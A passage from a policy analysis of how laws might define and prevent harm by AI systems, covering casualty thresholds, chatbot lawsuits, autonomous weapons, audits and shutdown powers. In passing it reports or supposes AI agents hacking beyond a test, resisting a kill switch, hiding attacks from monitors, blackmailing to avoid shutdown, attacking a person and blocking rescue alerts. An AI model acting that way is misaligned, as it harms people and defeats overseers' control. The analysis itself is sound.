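The Kill Switch Act's threshold is lower than California's in some respects, but it counts deaths and not injuries. If an AI system caused a chemical leak that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody, the leak would reach California's casualty figure. It would reach the Kill Switch Act's threshold only if it also did $100 million in damage.

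How a law adds up harm may matter as much as the number of casualties it requires. An earlier version of SB 53 required more than 100 casualties but let them come from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The enacted law counts only harm from a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to 60 deaths in 60 different homes, a regulator might have been able to add them together under the earlier wording but probably can't under the enacted law.

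No publicly known incident of 2026 reached either threshold. The worst case linked to AI was the February mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, by someone who had discussed violence with ChatGPT. The shooter killed eight people and then herself, and 25 others were injured, according to WTOP News' *Families of Canada school shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026). The behaviours listed in the Kill Switch Act count even without casualties, but including them would have added few incidents.

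| Case | Known harm | Kill Switch Act triggers that need no casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Break-in, copied data, repair work | Probably excluded as testing |
| Anthropic's four breaches | Stolen credentials, deleted records | Probably excluded as testing |
| British government test | Attempts to manipulate real people | Probably excluded as testing |
| Agent's attack on a matplotlib maintainer | Public attack on one person | Arguable, as an unintended goal |
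| Tumbler Ridge shooting | Eight victims killed, 25 people injured | Probably none |

However, SB 53's threshold describes a risk, which a developer has to plan for before anybody dies. An incident without casualties can be evidence of that risk. After July, OpenAI could hardly claim that a large cyberattack by its own agents was unforeseeable.

The best argument for a high threshold is that it limits drastic powers to emergencies. Switching off a model can disrupt thousands of businesses, and courts already deal with ordinary injuries and losses. A high threshold also gives developers a short list of dangers to prepare for. Supporters of a lower threshold can reply that copies of the same model run in many places at once, so a fault that kills three people in one warehouse may soon kill people in others. They can argue that a government shouldn't have to wait for ten deaths, let alone fifty,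 before using those powers.

These arguments are about different government powers. A high threshold of harm makes sense for ordering a halt to a model, but it makes little sense for requiring incident reports, which are useful mainly because they come before a disaster.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is trying to avoid thresholds. In November he sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, arguing that the company is a public nuisance because its practices endanger the public and critical infrastructure. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If Bonta's argument succeeds, exposing people to danger would be enough for a court order, regardless of the number of casualties.

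### Chatbots accused of encouraging suicide and violence

The deaths people most often blame on AI followed conversations with chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user of the chatbots, died by suicide. Character.AI argued that the constitutional protection of free speech covered its chatbots' output, but in 2025 the trial judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

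In October, eight states each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that the company built ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that it therefore reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages self-harm and helps people plan violence. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), the states are suing under consumer protection and public nuisance law, and want penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT treats young users. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. It has also denied any link between its products and the allegations in an earlier suit by Florida, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

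The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs focus more on what OpenAI's staff knew. About eight months before the shooting, the company's automated system flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and attack planning". The plaintiffs allege that a safety team recommended telling the police and that company leaders vetoed this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). OpenAI banned the account, and the shooter opened another.

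OpenAI says it considered a referral at the time but decided the activity did not meet its threshold. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not notifying the police, and the company says it has since strengthened how it assesses and escalates threats. It rejects the claim that its decision-makers do not prioritise safety.

The litigation has grown to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia has also sued, alleging unsafe design and negligent failure to warn. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that the province wants OpenAI to pay for a new school. The families' lawyers chose to sue in California partly because Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families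 suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026). No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations in these suits or the eight states' suits are true.

#### Negligent design or deliberate harm

Negligent design fits most of these allegations better than deliberate harm. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on users' ratings, and the chatbot learns to agree with users because they rate agreement highly. A user writes that his neighbours are poisoning him, and the chatbot agrees. It would have given the same answer if agreeing had done him no harm, so the harm is a side effect under the counterfactual test of intent. The developer did not want the harm either. But the developer could have foreseen that some users would be delusional, tested for this and trained the chatbot to respond differently. A negligent design claim can succeed on those facts without a finding about the chatbot's intent.

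The term "deliberate harm" would fit better if a chatbot had learned to work against the user. If training rewarded long conversations, the chatbot might discourage a lonely teenager from confiding in his parents because doing so would reduce the time he spent chatting. Ashton's definitions would count his isolation as intended, since it would be a means of keeping him in the conversation. To prove this, investigators would need training records and replays, which a family suing a company may find hard to get.

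Tumbler Ridge fits neither description neatly. If the plaintiffs are right that leaders knew of a specific danger and overruled their own safety team, the company's conduct looks closer to recklessness than to a design mistake. But people would have made that reckless decision, and a guardrail on the model's own choices might not have changed it. If OpenAI's account is right, its staff made a judgement that turned out to be terribly wrong, which is negligence at most.

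Failing to call the police is also an omission, so the plaintiffs need a duty that sets the baseline. Since the 1970s, California courts have required psychotherapists to take steps to protect people whom a patient threatens. A court may now have to decide whether a chatbot company has a similar duty. A strict duty could save lives, but it would lead companies to read more private conversations and report many people who were never going to hurt anyone.

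#### Rules for companion chatbots

In suicide cases, a company can argue that the user was already ill and might have died without the chatbot. The family will compare what happened with what would have happened if the chatbot had stopped and given him a crisis line. California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, in force since January 2026, makes the family's comparison easier to defend. It requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know are minors that they are talking to software and should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. Failing to make a required referral is therefore a breach of a legal duty, though the family still has to show that the breach caused an injury.

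China's rules on human-like AI took effect in July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 covered services for the public that simulate a personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft required providers to watch for signs of harmful use and intervene, and required a human operator to take over the conversation in some cases of suspected suicide risk. This guardrail could work even when the model's own training fails, but it requires close monitoring of very private conversations. The draft also treated content that endangers national interests or the social order as harmful, and required training data to reflect "core socialist values". A government that defines harm this broadly can use monitoring meant to prevent suicide to suppress political criticism as well.

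## When a person orders the harm

An autonomous weapon that kills an enemy soldier has worked as intended, unlike a chatbot that encourages suicide. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, most recently in a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The group's working draft, *Rolling text* (2025), applies the term to weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening. A person may still decide in advance what kind of target to look for. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the weapon then uses its sensors to find something that fits, so the operator may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

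The harm done by a weapon like this is deliberate on almost any definition, because someone wants people of a certain description dead and has a machine choose which of them to kill. A general duty to prevent deliberate harm would therefore outlaw the weapon unless the legislature specified who may authorise harm. A legislature can exempt the armed forces, require human judgment over the use of force, or ban some systems and allow the rest.

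### Rules in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act exempts systems that governments or companies supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army passed its crowd-tracking software to a city's police force for ordinary policing, the act would apply to the police. The FRONTIER Act excludes only *lawful* federal activity, so on its face an unlawful military use would not be excluded.

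The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Unless an exception applies, senior officials must also approve a new autonomous weapon before development starts and again before troops receive it. The department can change these rules without Congress's approval.

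Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants limits that the department cannot change by itself. She told defence officials at a hearing that Congress had given them "really no law" on AI, according to Newswav. Her AI Guardrails Act of March 2026 would bar the department from using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, to conduct mass surveillance within the United States, or to kill with autonomous weapons without human involvement. Her office argues in its summary, *AI Guardrails Act*, that the nuclear decision belongs to the president alone and that people must stay accountable for decisions to use lethal force. It presents the surveillance ban as reinforcing existing constitutional protections.

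Descriptions of the limit on lethal force differ, so it is unclear how strict it would be. In a press release, Senator Slotkin's office says that humans would authorise "when and how" autonomous weapons fire. The summary says only that humans would set the parameters for the use of force, which they could do hours before a weapon picks its target. The bill, as quoted by Responsible Statecraft, forbids killing "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". That wording is close to the directive's, and the Pentagon insists it already complies with the limits Slotkin is seeking. The bill might therefore change little about how the department fights, but it would prevent a later defense secretary from dropping the standard without Congress.

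Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's rival bill goes further. It would ban the development of offensive fully autonomous weapons and forbid using AI to target or launch nuclear weapons, according to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026). A ban on launching alone would still allow an AI system to pick the targets that a president then approves.

Some of these ideas have reached the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee agreed to include AI and autonomous-weapons rules in the committee's draft, though with less specific protection against domestic surveillance than some Democrats had proposed. In NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, Slotkin said she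 saw the inclusion of such limits as a sign of agreement between the parties.

### Appropriate judgment and meaningful control

Campaigners for a treaty usually ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 popularised in 2013. The phrase has no agreed definition, but most versions require that the people using a weapon understand the target and its surroundings, can predict what the weapon will do, and can limit or stop it. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" is more flexible, because the necessary judgment can vary with the weapon and the situation, and a commander can exercise all of it before launch.

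A case adapted from the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) separates the two. At six in the morning, a commander learns that enemy soldiers are travelling in a white civilian bus. She releases an autonomous drone to search 30 kilometres of road for up to eight hours and destroy the bus when it finds it. The drone has no radio link, because the enemy would jam one. At nine the soldiers get off, and the owner puts the bus back on its usual route. At noon the drone finds the bus, which is now full of villagers.

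The commander has a reasonable defence under the "appropriate judgment" standard. She had good information that the bus was a lawful target, she used a tested weapon, and she limited the area and the time. A critic could argue that eight hours was too long for a target that can change so quickly, and the word "appropriate" is too vague to show which of them is right. She fails the "meaningful control" standard because the strike was unlawful from nine o'clock and nobody was in a position to notice the change or call the drone back. She could have met that standard by waiting until she had the bus in view and giving the drone only five minutes to hit it.

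Humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already requires attackers to cancel a strike if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. In this case, no one who could cancel the strike ever finds out that the target is civilian.

Neither standard necessarily requires a person to approve every shot. A warship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles over open sea for a few minutes, with a sailor at the off switch, would probably pass both. Approval also doesn't guarantee control, because an officer who approves 80 computer-selected targets an hour has 45 seconds for each and may end up trusting the computer. The UN draft calls this automation bias and asks states to reduce it.

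That draft combines the two phrases into "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under it, states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should also prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, and make sure that it can be switched off in time or can disable itself. The bus strike would probably not meet this standard, because those responsible couldn't adequately anticipate and control its effects. But the draft only uses the word "should", and governments interpret its language differently. Türkiye told the group that the words on control and judgment create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control, according to another transcript, from the United Nations' *Seventh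 Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The ICRC prefers firm prohibitions. It proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Under these rules, the commander could not have sent the drone after the bus. The ICRC argues that it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon aimed at people would not seriously risk breaking the law, since wounded and surrendering soldiers are protected too. Such a rule is much easier to check than one about judgment, because an inspector can look at what the weapon is programmed to recognise. However, it would also rule out some lawful attacks.

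### The United Nations talks of 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In September the expert group adopted its final report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, the final version dropped references to the design and development of weapons and to their predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those cuts matter for guardrails because a rule about use applies to the commander who releases the drone, while a rule about design would also apply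 to the engineers who built it without any way to recognise that a bus has changed hands.

By then 76 states supported negotiating a binding treaty, including 70 of the convention's members, a majority. In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

The parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night from the viewpoint of a group that campaigns for a treaty. At about two in the morning, the draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

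The outcome is two more years of talks. The experts may recommend a binding protocol, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" that keeps a treaty possible. There is reason to doubt that one will follow. The previous review conference, in 2021, also told the experts to "elaborate" possible measures, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), and Russia and the United States can still veto a treaty. Willing states could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the treaties banning anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. But Russia, China and the United States have joined neither treaty, so a new one negotiated that way might not bind the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons.

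Activists say that drones able to choose and strike targets by themselves have already been used in war to a limited extent, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. No army has deployed them widely.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A developer can also set its own limits on military use, as Anthropic did. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to back down over concerns that the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones, and in February 2026 the Trump administration declared the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon's spokesman said the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons that operate without human involvement. So the dispute was more about who gets to decide on military uses than about the uses themselves.

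Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, considering a designation under a different law, sided with the Pentagon two to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorised national-security work, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces limits on its own product is not the sort of threat the statute lets the government blacklist, according to ABC News' *Federal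 appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies may still use it. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

On the majority's reasoning, a guardrail inside a model can count as a defect when the customer is an army. If Congress required every developer, without exception, to train its models to refuse harm, military suppliers would have to do roughly what led Anthropic to lose its Pentagon business. A military exemption would remove that conflict but would not settle whether a developer may keep its own limits when the law does not require them. Slotkin's approach avoids part of the problem by restricting the department instead of its suppliers. A supplier that trusted the department's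 reading of "appropriate" would then have less reason to build the same restrictions into its product.

### Should armed forces be exempt?

Supporters of exemption point out that humanitarian law already requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. A civilian AI regulator has no experience judging air strikes, and a published safety framework for a weapon could show an enemy how to defeat it. Rivals may not accept the same limits, and Slotkin herself wants the armed forces to adopt AI "at speed and at scale". Russia adds that autonomous weapons can reduce harm. A drone that reliably recognised ambulances might spare people whom a frightened soldier would shoot, but a government that makes this argument should be willing to test whether its drones can do this.

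Opponents reply that humanitarian law places its duties on people, who can't carry them out with a weapon whose behaviour they can't predict. That law also applies only in armed conflict, and much of what a defence ministry does with AI is ordinary office work. If the ministry's AI purchasing agent broke into a supplier's computers to speed up a delivery, the laws of war wouldn't apply.

Exemptions also tend to cover more than their supporters need. A commander who orders an attack on a radar station has not ordered the drone to ignore a recall signal to complete the attack. In July, OpenAI's agents were instructed to hack within a test and continued hacking outside it, and a military hacking agent could do the same with better tools. A legislature could exempt only the harm that a person with legal authority has ordered, and keep the duties to test the system, record what it does and ensure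 that it can be stopped. Inspectors with security clearance could check compliance in secret. Recall links would still be a military weakness because an enemy can jam or trace them, but that is a reason to adjust one duty rather than drop them all.

### Police robots and armed guards

In 2016, Dallas police used a remotely controlled robot to deliver a bomb that killed a gunman who had shot five officers dead. In 2022, San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police use robots for deadly force in emergencies, then reversed themselves a week later after protests. In both cities, the plan was for a person to make the decision and the robot to carry it out, so existing law on police shootings could apply to that person.

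An autonomous police robot would be much harder to justify than an autonomous weapon in war. A soldier may generally attack an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat, but human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A robot programmed to shoot any adult holding a rifle could not tell a murderer from a frightened homeowner. The ICRC concludes that using autonomous weapons against people in law enforcement would probably violate human rights law.

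Police officers may also shoot to save their own lives. A robot has no life to protect and can wait, retreat or be shot, so a legislature could reasonably hold it to a stricter standard. The difficult case is a gunman killing hostages when the robot's radio link fails. If a person must authorise deadly force, the robot could not shoot, and people who could have been saved might die. That situation should be rare, whereas a flaw in the robot's judgment would be present in every copy a police force owned.

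Private guards usually have little more authority to use force than anyone else, and courts ruled on their automated equivalent long ago. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), an Iowa couple had rigged a shotgun to fire at whoever opened a bedroom door in their empty farmhouse. It badly injured a man who had come to steal old bottles and jars, and the state's supreme court upheld his award of damages. The owners could not lawfully have shot him for that in person, so they could not set a machine to do it for them. The same principle applies to an armed security robot, even though it is more selective than a rigged shotgun. The Model Penal Code is stricter. It does not justify using a device likely to kill or seriously injure people to protect property, however selective the device is.

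### Self-defence and defence of others

Suppose a care robot sees a visitor attacking the elderly woman it looks after. A rule that no AI system may harm anyone would let it do no more than call for help. A person in the room could lawfully use reasonable force to protect her, and many families would want the robot to hold the attacker's arms. But the visitor might be a paramedic restraining her during a seizure. The law often excuses a person who makes a reasonable mistake of this kind. For a robot, somebody would have to decide what counts as reasonable, which would depend on what its maker could have tested.

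A workable rule could permit a robot to block or hold an attacker, or lock a door, when someone is in immediate danger, but require a human to decide on anything likely to cause serious injury. The maker would have to show how often the robot mistakes someone helping for an attacker. The same division suits software. A company's security agent may cut off an intruder's access, but US computer-crime law gives the company no general right to have the agent break into the intruder's machines in return.

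None of this supports letting an AI system use force to protect itself. A person's right of self-defence rests on the value of that person's life, while the owner of a damaged robot can repair it or claim compensation. If the law recognised this right for machines, a developer could argue that an agent that blackmailed an executive to avoid being switched off was acting in self-defence.

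## The forms a legal duty could take

A law that defines deliberate harm must also specify what developers have to do. Suppose a laboratory is about to release a model that customers will use to run warehouses. In 1,000 simulated emergencies, the model blocks an injured worker's rescue alert three times to keep the conveyor line moving. The laboratory's obligations then depend on which of six kinds of duty the law imposes.

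| Duty | Main examples | Who decides whether the developer has done enough |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | Mostly the developer, which writes the framework |
| Take reasonable care | Senate draft of September 2026 | The Commerce Department, and in a dispute probably a court |
| Meet standards that outsiders check | Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 813 and AB 1405, FRONTIER Act, EU code of practice | Auditors and regulators |
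| Keep the ability to shut a model down, and obey emergency orders | AI Kill Switch Act, Anthropic's draft bill, California's November proposal | An official or a judge |
| Build agents that obey the law themselves | Law-following AI, an academic proposal | Whoever approves the agent for use |
| Do not build superintelligence | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal department |

The duties become roughly more demanding down the table, and one statute can combine several of them, as the FRONTIER Act does.

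### Publish a safety plan and follow it

California's *SB 53* requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework explains how the company identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and which recognised standards it follows. It must also cover models the company uses only in-house, including the risk that one gets around oversight. The company sends its assessments of the risks from in-house use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

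The developer largely sets its own standard. If the laboratory's framework rules out releasing a model that has blocked a safety alert in testing, the laboratory has to hold the model back, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't. If the framework only requires staff to consider such findings, a single meeting may be enough to comply. The framework might not mention the fault, because the act concerns catastrophic risk and blocked alerts would kill workers one at a time.

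This arrangement gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its framework vague, since a specific promise is easier to break. Publication partly offsets this, because customers and journalists can see when a company weakens a commitment.

Incident reports give the state information that a framework can't. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, while New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. But few events meet the threshold for reporting. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that advocates of stricter regulation want to lower it so that developers would have to report more break-ins like those in July.

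The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes the existing requirements as largely about public reporting. That focus was a compromise. The vetoed SB 1047 would also have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. In September 2026, after the break-ins, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to require both.

### Take reasonable care

A duty of care holds developers to a standard they don't write themselves. Senators Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar have discussed a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products.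 The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of unsafe models, with a role for the federal courts (Reuters, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*).

Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". American courts have a well-known guide from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, in which Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

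*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it and *L* the size of the loss.

Suppose the laboratory could fix the warehouse fault with extra training that costs $4 million. Its customers' agents will handle 2,000 rescue alerts a year and, at the rate seen in testing, block six of them. If a third of the blocked alerts lead to a death, two workers will die each year. American regulators commonly value a prevented death at more than $10 million. The expected loss is therefore over $20 million a year, so releasing the model without the extra training would be unreasonable.

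A developer might be held responsible even if its rivals release models with similar faults. In a 1932 case, Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs had them, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. After July 2026, a laboratory that ran hacking tests with a live internet connection could hardly defend itself by saying that others had done the same.

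The weakness of the standard is that a developer may not know whether it did enough until an official or a court decides. The numbers in Hand's formula are guesses when nobody has seen the harm before. The duty also allows some harm, since a laboratory that took every reasonable step would have complied even if its agent then killed someone. Because the Senate draft concerns only catastrophic risks, it would leave two deaths a year to ordinary negligence law, which usually applies after somebody is hurt.

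*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that the talks ran into trouble over how far the bill should go. The senators' public statements suggest one possible difference. Cruz spoke of catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", while Klobuchar spoke of the greatest risks from AI models in general and wanted developers to test their models with government experts. A bill limited to Cruz's description would probably not cover an agent that breaks into servers.

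Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement on the text, so his committee could not take it up before the election. President Trump had already suggested he would not sign new rules, saying existing powers were adequate.

### Meet standards that outsiders check

#### State audits

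Illinois's SB 315 still relies on a plan the developer writes, but adds a yearly outside audit. The auditor could catch a developer that ignored its own rule about blocked alerts, but could do much less about one that never wrote such a rule.

California is building a system in which the state supplies the rules. Newsom has signed AB 1405, which creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, and SB 813, which creates a commission to write the standards that auditors apply. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses the June version of the bill, which gave the commission seven members, including representatives of AI businesses, workers and civil society. The commission would publish minimum standards for testing whether a system complies with state law and advanced standards for testing whether it goes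 well beyond that. Only auditors with proven expertise, which the bill calls independent verification organisations, could audit against the advanced standards.

That version of SB 813 did not require developers to commission audits, and failing to meet a standard would not by itself have made a developer liable. California therefore has laws to create auditors and standards but does not yet require frontier developers to use them.

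#### The California report of November 2026

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published by the California Government Operations Agency on 16 November, recommends compulsory outside verification. The state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency. Licensed verification organisations would turn these standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would test models during training and development as well as after release, so the duty would cover in-house tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

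The state, rather than the warehouse laboratory, could then set the limit on blocked alerts, and a verifier would check whether the model met it. To keep companies from picking lenient verifiers, the report suggests that state officials might assign them. The state could also revoke a verifier's licence.

The other recommendations, as CalMatters lists them, include:

- reporting critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days;
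- protecting contractors and former employees who act as whistleblowers;
- making developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development;
- allowing the government to limit the use of AI to design new AI.

The report covers only catastrophic risk, so a standard for cases where a single alert is blocked would have to come later. Its co-authors argue that a system of qualified auditors would make testing for other harms easier.

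None of this binds anyone until the legislature acts. Legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

#### Federal proposals and the EU code

The federal FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security who could license outside organisations. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* says these organisations would assess a company's practices and how it responds to the risks it detects.

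Anthropic also wants outside evaluation. Its June 2026 framework, the basis for its draft bill, would give evaluators access to the company's most capable models and an unredacted version of its latest risk report. In a published review, the evaluators would then say whether they disagree with the company's conclusions. Under the draft bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the company could pay them as long as the payment did not affect their independence.

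The European Union already imposes binding duties, and its code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers a way to show that they meet them. A company that signs the code's safety chapter assesses four risks in particular: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines in advance how much risk it will accept, reports its assessment of each model to the European Commission's AI Office, and in most cases brings in independent evaluators. As in California, the developer proposes the limit, but it must justify it to a regulator that can demand more.

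Nearly all these standards apply to developers. If the warehouse company bought a sound model and then gave it a goal that penalised every stoppage, an audit of the developer might not reveal the problem. One federal proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, addresses the companies that use agents. The bill, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced in September, calls for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines on how organisations should keep track of agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do.

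### Shut a model down on demand

A model can pass its audits and still do something dangerous later. The AI Kill Switch Act would therefore require companies to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down completely. When writing the detailed rules, Homeland Security would have to consider a graduated approach. A company facing a credible risk might first slow the model down or disable one capability, and suspend the model only if that failed. It might also move customers to a backup or an earlier version. In the warehouse, an earlier version could keep the conveyor line running while the laboratory repaired the new one.

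California's November report would go further and require developers to show that they can shut a model down. That seems sensible, because a control that should work in theory may still fail. One OpenAI agent did not respond to a kill switch and kept running until people intervened manually, according to *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* in Tom's Hardware.

#### Who gives the order

The harder choice is who may order a shutdown and whether a court has to agree first.

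| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft bill | California's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | State officials |
| Trigger | A listed incident has occurred | An imminent risk of catastrophic harm | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control |
| When a halt takes effect | On the secretary's order | After the judge rules | At once |
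| How the company can object | Petition to the department, or federal appeals court | In the case before the judge | Court review, with a possible temporary injunction |

Suppose an outside evaluator finds that a widely used model is preparing to attack a power company's computers and hiding this from the developer's monitoring software. Under the Kill Switch Act, the concealment would count as an incident, so the secretary could order a halt the same day. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives gives the developer 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the department does not answer within five days, the petition fails. The developer can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its being issued.

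Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would have up to 72 hours to report to the Commerce Department, which would then take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours in other kinds of cases, so the process might take from a day to most of a week. The model could keep running until the judge ruled, unless the developer chose to stop it.

In California the order would take effect on the Monday if the company refused to act. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and to lift the order once the danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what happened.

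The case for letting officials act without waiting for a court depends on how much harm the delay could allow. If a shutdown costs the company and its customers $50 million a day and the attack would do $1 billion in damage, a one-day shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of the attack happening that day is above 5%. Officials will rarely know that chance precisely, but even a small chance of catastrophic harm can justify a short interruption.

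Officials can make mistakes or act from bad motives, which is a reason to require a judge's approval first. Anthropic recently faced this danger in its dispute with the Pentagon. An order based on a false alarm could also disrupt hospitals and banks that depend on the model. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed the Federal Aviation Administration as a template for AI regulation, and that agency can act in an emergency without a judge's approval, as it did when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. A legislature could combine the two approaches by letting an order take effect at once but expire after a few days unless a judge extends it.

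Anthropic's draft would also bar every federal body except the Commerce Department from ordering a company to stop releasing a model. The Kill Switch Act gives its power to Homeland Security, so if Congress passed both as written, it would have to decide which one prevails. The FRONTIER Act is broader in that it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the *development* of AI that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so the secretary could stop a dangerous training run before there was anything to release.

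The US government can already interrupt access to a model in some circumstances. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on one of them. The order restricted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month. A law with graduated measures might have allowed a narrower response.

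#### What a shutdown cannot reach

A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but if it has published the model's weights, an order to the developer won't stop copies that other people may be running. A shutdown also comes too late to prevent harm that takes only minutes, such as the blocked rescue alert. The warehouse laboratory could comply fully with a shutdown duty and still release its model without fixing the fault.

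### Build agents that obey the law

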